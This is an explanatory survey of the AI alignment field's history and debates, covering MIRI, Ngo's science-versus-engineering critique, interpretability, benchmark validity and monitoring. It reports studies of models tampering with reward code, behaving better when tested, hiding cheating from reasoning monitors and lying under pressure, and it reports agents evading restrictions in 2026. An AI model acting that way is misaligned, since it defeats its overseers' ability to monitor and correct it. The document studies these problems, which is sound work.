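| Logical induction | Yes | No | No | None so far |
| RLHF | Little | Yes | Almost everywhere | Weak, because people must be able to judge the answers |
| Debate between AI systems | Some | In some tests | Hardly | Only if honest arguments reliably win |
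| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Little | Yes | Yes | Only while the reasoning stays readable and honest |

Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, impressed the reviewer whose praise helped MIRI win a larger Open Philanthropy grant in 2017. But it is far too slow for practical use, and nobody has used it to make a chatbot safer. RLHF, by contrast, improved behaviour that people could judge, and companies adopted it quickly, but it gives little assurance about work too hard for people to check.

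In *leogao's Shortform*, leogao distinguishes the alignment problems of current AI from those of future systems. He supposes that AI will soon be able to build its own successors without any scientific breakthrough, which he calls a huge assumption. The first AI in the chain would then have to be aligned, and each AI would have to be able to align the next. He thinks a system about as well aligned as current models would roughly meet the first condition. Current models sometimes lie or flatter, but they mostly try to do what people ask, and these faults seem to him much easier to fix than the full alignment problem.

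The second condition is harder to test, and small chances of failure compound. If each AI had a 95 percent chance of passing on its aims intact to its successor, those aims would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. Most of the measured improvements in current models concern the start of this chain.

Two experiments from 2024 suggest that researchers can't assume a fix that works in one setting will work in another. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks at which it could cheat, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model tampered with the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to do that. Training it not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

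Yang and colleagues extended OpenAI's experiment in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. They found that the strong model could behave well on matters the weak model understood but badly on others. The problem worsened as the gap between the two models grew. Both experiments used artificial set-ups, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### MIRI gives up on research as its main work

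MIRI had started to lose confidence earlier. In 2020 it reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, which its leaders had favoured most, and said they were looking for better ones. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI now thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, which it expected to result from people losing control of AI more intelligent than themselves.

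Meanwhile, politics had begun to look more promising, because the release of ChatGPT had made many people willing to discuss the risk of extinction. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute's new priority was public communication and policy change, though it would continue to support some technical research. It hoped governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI work for long enough to find "some realistic path forward". By December, MIRI (2024) said an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless an international effort suspended that work. MIRI's agent foundations team had left by then to continue its research elsewhere.

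MIRI was probably sincere, since a research institute has little to gain from admitting that research won't be enough. But its statement compared the pace of alignment research with the pace of AI, and that comparison would have become less favourable after ChatGPT even if alignment researchers had been doing better than ever. The statement also depended on MIRI's view of how much researchers needed to discover. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, and people to correct each version before building the next, could accept everything MIRI said about the state of the theory and still be fairly hopeful.

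The statement is also weak evidence about kinds of research MIRI did not do. MIRI knew better than anyone how its own programme had gone, but it had long doubted that experiments on existing models would help, so the rapid growth of such experiments did not change its mind.

### Ngo's case that the field gave up science

Richard Ngo makes a different complaint in his 2026 history of the field, that alignment began as an attempt to found a new science and turned into engineering. He doesn't claim that AI will probably end in disaster, and in a discussion with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind he put the chance at below 50 percent.

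In an earlier essay, *Defining alignment research*, Ngo had drawn this distinction between engineering, which aims mainly to make things work, and science, which aims mainly to understand how they work. In his view, science advances when people find new concepts that fit together and replace the old picture. He does not insist on mathematics, and accepts that experiments or philosophy can produce such concepts. But he wants them to apply to new cases, as Newton's laws applied to comets that nobody had yet seen. A change in training that stops a particular chatbot from lying is useful, but it may reveal little about a system built differently.

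Whether findings apply beyond the cases already studied matters more in alignment than in most subjects, because the goal is to control systems that don't exist yet. Ngo thinks a scientific solution would let people know that such a system should be safe before they switch it on. He thinks engineering might also succeed, but people would need luck, which he would prefer not to rely on. He reports that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him the best way to follow the company's progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. That is a sensible test of a product, but it can't settle whether a much more capable model would behave well once people could no longer check its work.

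His main example is scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people can't check unaided. RLHF was meant to be a first step toward it. *What just happened?* claims that, roughly speaking, the next step never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to other AI systems. Ngo acknowledges that work on debate has produced substantial theoretical results, but he has not seen a major insight among them.

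Debate also has some experimental support. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had strong language models debate in front of weaker ones, which acted as judges. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, the judges also did better with a debate than on their own, but on other kinds of task the results of that comparison were mixed. So researchers did attempt the next step, and it partly worked, though debate is still a long way from a method anyone could trust with a superintelligence.

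The change Ngo describes appears in the dataset of 323 events in the field's history. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. The number of foundations and strategy events fell much less, from six of the nine events in the first period to about five of the 82 non-grant events in the last. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because the later period is shorter and its records are more thorough, but they suggest that a small amount of theoretical work continued while engineering work grew a great deal.

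### Why easy results might win

Ngo and other pessimists think the field's incentives produced this outcome. Someone who joins a 12-week fellowship and needs a job afterwards can run an experiment on a language model and have a graph by the end, whereas a theoretical question may take years, with nothing to show for most of that time. A funder comparing applications can check whether a failure became rarer, but may have no way to tell a deep idea from a confused one. People who get results quickly then become the mentors and grant advisers who choose the next group.

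In December 2024 the independent researcher John Wentworth compared this process to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Even when everyone is honest, people pick problems they can make progress on, and fewer work on the hard problems that originally motivated the field.

Ngo finds the same habit in academic machine learning. Until recently, he says, most theory about reinforcement learning dealt with situations simple enough to list in a table, because it was easier to prove things about them. He blames the expectation that researchers will steadily publish short papers and defend each one separately, whereas Newton and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters.

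Rif Saurous, a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, gave Ngo an awkward example. Yann LeCun visited Saurous's laboratory and showed results from his neural networks, but the lab's members could not get such networks to train properly. They preferred methods that were easier to train and had better mathematical theory behind them, and each advantage seemed to justify the other. About ten years later, neural networks overtook those methods. In this case theoretical work was easier to present, but the people who made the breakthrough were working without much theory. A preference for presentable results can therefore hold back engineering as well as science.

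The evidence that funders caused the shift is mixed. Open Philanthropy's early decisions about MIRI fit the account fairly well, because it worried that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. Interpretability fits badly, because the dataset lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for it, yet researchers wrote far more papers on it than one would expect from that sum. The true amount of funding is higher, since companies pay their own interpretability teams and grants for general support can also fund the work. But newcomers seem to have taken up interpretability largely because it interested them and they could start with a modest computer, which supports the part of the argument about newcomers better than the part about funders.

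### Has theory done any better?

Several readers of Ngo's history, including some who sympathised with him, replied that little had come of agent foundations either. A professor of logic told Ngo that the 2013 paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others on probabilities and self-reference belongs in every logic textbook. If so, the paper is real progress in logic, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model.

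One reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any tidy theory would have to assume away everything important. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. A subject looks messy to anyone who doesn't understand it yet, whether or not a simple theory exists. He admitted that some fields have stayed messy, but his examples are successes, and nobody keeps a similar list of subjects where people looked for a simple theory and never found one.

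Another reader pointed out that only a few people had ever looked for such a theory of intelligence, while huge numbers had worked on deep learning. That is a fair excuse for the small output, but it also means the record is weak evidence of what a larger effort would achieve.

Critics also argue that engineering usually comes first. The standard example is the steam engine, which people were using long before thermodynamics explained it. A reader of Ngo's history objected that James Watt's improved engine had benefited from his friend Joseph Black's research on heat. In a discussion under the forum post *PSA*, commenters fought over more cases:

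- **General relativity** came almost entirely from theory. Albert Einstein published his equations in 1915, and the gravitational waves he predicted in 1916 were not detected directly until 2015.
- **Nuclear reactors** needed both. Before building one, physicists understood that a chain reaction would grow once each fission caused more than one other on average. But they had to measure how readily particular materials absorbed neutrons, because they could not calculate it from first principles.
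- **Stealth aircraft** depended heavily on calculation, according to one commenter, who credited the shape of the aircraft with far more of the reduction in radar signature than its materials. Another answered that developing the materials took plenty of trial and error.

The cases don't clearly support either camp. In most of them, theory and experiment advanced together, and people used a rough theory to choose experiments. The reactor may be the most useful comparison for alignment, because its builders had to understand the main danger before they ran the full experiment.

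Trial and error also requires that people survive their errors. When early steam boilers exploded, engineers could build better ones. One commenter argued that properly testing how to align superintelligence would require building the thing that might kill everyone, so theory is preferable even if it will probably fail. Defenders of experiments reply that researchers don't have to jump straight to superintelligence, and can instead test methods on each slightly stronger model and use that model to help with the next. The argument then returns to leogao's chain, and to whether failures would be visible and small enough to correct at every step.

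Some recent theory does apply to real networks. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small language models on sequences from a process with hidden states. In theory, an ideal predictor of such a process should track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities should form a particular geometric pattern. The researchers knew to look for this pattern before they examined the models, and they found it. This is the sort of science Ngo wants, but the networks were tiny, and knowing which hidden state a model expects is much simpler than knowing its goals.

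Ngo himself now hopes for something between the two camps. In *What just happened?* he suggests that companies may build AGI without understanding intelligence, and that researchers could still use a theory of intelligence to align it. He thinks Christiano's early division of the field didn't allow for this, since it treated understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build an AI from scratch.

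A deeper theory might also help people build more powerful AI. A reader made this objection to Ngo, who blames alignment researchers for speeding up AI, and added that scientific ideas tend to spread further than engineering tricks. Ngo agreed that he had not yet explained why theory would help alignment more than capabilities. Until he does, his case that agent foundations is reliably good to promote is incomplete, although his point about reach stands.

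### Pragmatic interpretability

The dispute became more specific when Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its goals. Interpretability had attracted people who wanted understanding for its own sake, so it seemed to test whether the scientific approach could work on real models.

One of the team's main tools had been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to something a person could recognise, such as deception or the French language. In March 2025 the team reported a test of how well these features could be used to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A "linear probe", a very simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did better, including on kinds of request it had not seen in training. The team decided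 to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues explained their new approach in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". They would stop aiming for a complete account of how a network computes its answers, and instead choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and measure their progress on specific tasks. One such problem is that models sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. A researcher can look for the internal signal of that recognition, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

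*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, describes the DeepMind team's approach as a hybrid and contrasts it with two purer positions. People who want full understanding are betting that it will prove useful in ways nobody can specify yet. Pure pragmatists want to improve a chosen measure and don't much care how. DeepMind's team still uses the tools of interpretability but judges them by whether they improve the chosen measure.

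Ngo saw this as another step away from science. Suppressing a model's awareness of tests could help engineers fix faults they would otherwise miss. But he feared that such work might come to produce evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders, and that nobody would use it to make a model more aligned.

Shah, who leads safety research at DeepMind, disagreed. He listed several partial methods, including reading a model's reasoning and AI control, and said that any of them could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know in advance that the problem was solved. He also thought that nearly all progress in the world came from what Ngo was calling engineering, which seemed to him to include a lot of ordinary academic science.

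Shah thinks that in complicated situations the chance of success tends to follow an S-shaped curve, so improvements help most when success is already about as likely as failure. An improvement that raised a 50 percent chance of success to 55 percent would raise a 2 percent chance to only about 2.4 percent. This helps to explain why DeepMind's researchers see value in partial methods while MIRI sees little. The curve is also why Ngo's position puzzled Shah, since someone who puts the risk of disaster below half should expect ordinary improvements to help.

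Ngo answered that people are bad at telling which changes are improvements. An approach might make things safer on average and still be a poor choice if nobody can be confident even about the direction of its effects. Shah agreed that almost any part of the field has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse. He thought that was true of nearly everything worth doing, and that the expected benefit was still large. Ngo conceded that he had exaggerated when he wrote that everyone seemed to have "given up".

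The probe outperformed the autoencoder, which modestly supports the pragmatists' view. Without a practical test, the team might have kept producing attractive features without learning that a simpler tool worked better. But the test measured usefulness for only one job, so it could not show that a full understanding of networks is impossible, or that it would be useless if achieved.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

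Judging a method by a measured result works only if the measurement is a good one. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks, or standard tests, measure anything beyond a model's general ability. The concern was that a company could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise, and present the rise as progress in safety. Their method had three steps:

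1. Collect the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the tests on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted total of these scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. This total, known as the first principal component, captured about three-quarters of the difference, so it works well as a single capability score.
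3. Across all the models, correlate the capability score with the score on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that safety scores rise in step with capability, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means that safety scores fall as capability rises.

Some of the results, in round numbers:

| Safety test | What it asks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Does the model avoid common misconceptions? | About 0.8 |
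| ETHICS | Does it predict people's moral judgements? | About 0.8 |
| Brier score | Are its stated probabilities accurate? | Above 0.9 |
| Calibration error | Does its confidence match how often it is right? | About 0.2 |
| WMDP | Does it lack knowledge useful for making weapons? | Below −0.8 |

At a correlation of 0.8, capability accounts for about 64 percent (0.8²) of the variation in the safety scores. TruthfulQA was one of the field's best-known tests of honesty, but a model with more factual knowledge will usually pick the true answer more often, whether or not it is more honest.

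Comparing the two measures of confidence shows how a test can measure capability without anyone noticing. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. Both have a calibration error of zero because their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. It is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the second. The first model scores much better only because it answers more questions correctly.

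The study gives good reason to doubt claims of progress based on the first three tests, but it doesn't show that those tests are worthless. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, people are safer in that respect, even if no safety researcher deserves the credit. Even if scores correlate highly with ability across many models, a training method could still make one model more truthful than others of the same ability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

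The study covered models available by 2024, so its figures may not hold for later ones. It also came largely from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has long wanted safety researchers to focus on improvements that don't simply follow from making AI more capable. But the calculation is easy to repeat, and anyone who suspects bias can try it with other models.

In 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, a better test of honesty. It first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, for example by giving it the role of a company spokesman. The model counts as lying only if it contradicts its own stated belief, so ignorance doesn't count against it. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and many leading models lied often under pressure. The researchers also found simple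 methods that made models somewhat more honest. This is a small but clear example of progress, since criticism of one measure led to a better one and then to a way of improving the result.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI systems doing alignment research had reduced ten chosen failures. This is evidence that the engineering approach works by its own standards. If AI can do some of the work of safety researchers, the field's shortage of experienced people may matter less, and safety work could speed up as AI advances.

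The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* helps show how much follows from such a result. He separates research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only requires checking whether a number has gone up. Ordinary empirical science also requires judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion, which takes more skill but is familiar. Conceptual work, such as arguing that a whole approach will or won't hold up for a superintelligence, is much harder to judge because experts disagree and no experiment will settle the matter soon.

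Reducing chosen failures belongs mostly to the easier end of this range, because someone has already noticed the failure and decided how to measure it. An automated researcher might be very good at this and still be no help in finding a failure that nobody has thought of. If it were misaligned, people would also be least likely to catch it misleading them in the conceptual work. Carlsmith also worries that AI might automate capabilities research first and leave too little time for the slower parts of alignment.

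Ngo regards automated alignment research as one of the field's current mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his history, quotes him as calling it very similar to research that simply maximises capabilities. An AI that can plan alignment experiments can probably plan other experiments too. If Ngo is right, Anthropic's result still stands, but it may not bring safety researchers any closer to catching up.

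In 2026, however, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such monitoring had worked well in an OpenAI experiment published in March 2025. A second model caught 95 percent of one kind of cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the first model's actions.

When the researchers in that experiment trained a model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intentions. Later in 2025, researchers from several companies and institutes warned that developers could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning by changing how they trained them. OpenAI's 2026 report suggests that they were right to worry. Safety methods can become less effective from one model to the next, even after companies have adopted them, though the report doesn't mean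 that monitoring has stopped working.

Several times during the year, AI agents got around restrictions and interfered with outside computer systems, so the methods leading companies used were not yet enough to control their own models.

The year's results therefore show more progress in reducing measured failures than in justifying trust in stronger systems. They also illustrate how the first can happen without the second, since a company can fix known faults while its next model gains a new ability that may undermine one of the company's methods for finding faults.

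### What the counts can support

Counts of staff, money and papers measure how much effort goes into a field. They support the view that many more people can now make a living from AI safety, and that officials and companies can find someone to ask about it. This matters because in 2010 the field could hardly have tested most of its ideas. But effort is necessary for progress without guaranteeing it, as interpretability research illustrates. The dataset's narrower search for papers on the subject found about 34 in 2020 and 657 in 2025. That same year, one of the leading teams decided that its main tool was not working well enough and gave up its most ambitious goal.

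That team had learned something important, but a count of papers hardly reflects this, since it rises by only one or two. The count would also have risen if the team had continued without ever running its practical test.

It isn't even clear how many people the counts should include. *PSA* claims in its title that almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligence. Its two writers, who don't work on alignment, said the only direct work they could name was at Christiano's former research centre, parts of Google DeepMind and probably a new organisation called Sequent, and by some scattered individuals. They classed most of the rest of the field as indirect work, such as control, policy and testing models for dangerous abilities. They had replaced an earlier title, which they called unnecessarily provocative.

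An experienced commenter estimated that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, including those who study how models generalise, look inside them, or develop better ways to supervise them. He accepted that most investment went into gradual improvements that might break down during an intelligence explosion, but he thought it would be a huge mistake to say they didn't help. McAleese had counted about 600 technical staff in 2025. Depending on the definition, that workforce could include a small team or several hundred people working on the founders' problem, and counting employees more carefully wouldn't resolve the difference.

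The counts give the pessimists little support either. Theory's share of the field has shrunk, but that doesn't prove that theory declined, since the dataset has six early theory events and five recent ones. The lack of a solution after so much hiring also doesn't prove that the new researchers failed, since most of them have been in the field for only a few years and nobody knows how hard the problem is.

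A more useful statistic would be how often a safety method works on the next generation of models without changes. Before training a new model, companies could record how well they expect each method to work on it, then publish the result. Repeated success would be some reason to trust the methods on systems slightly stronger than today's, though a sudden jump in ability could still make them fail. By OpenAI's own account, reading a model's reasoning would have done worse on such a test with its newest model than with earlier ones.
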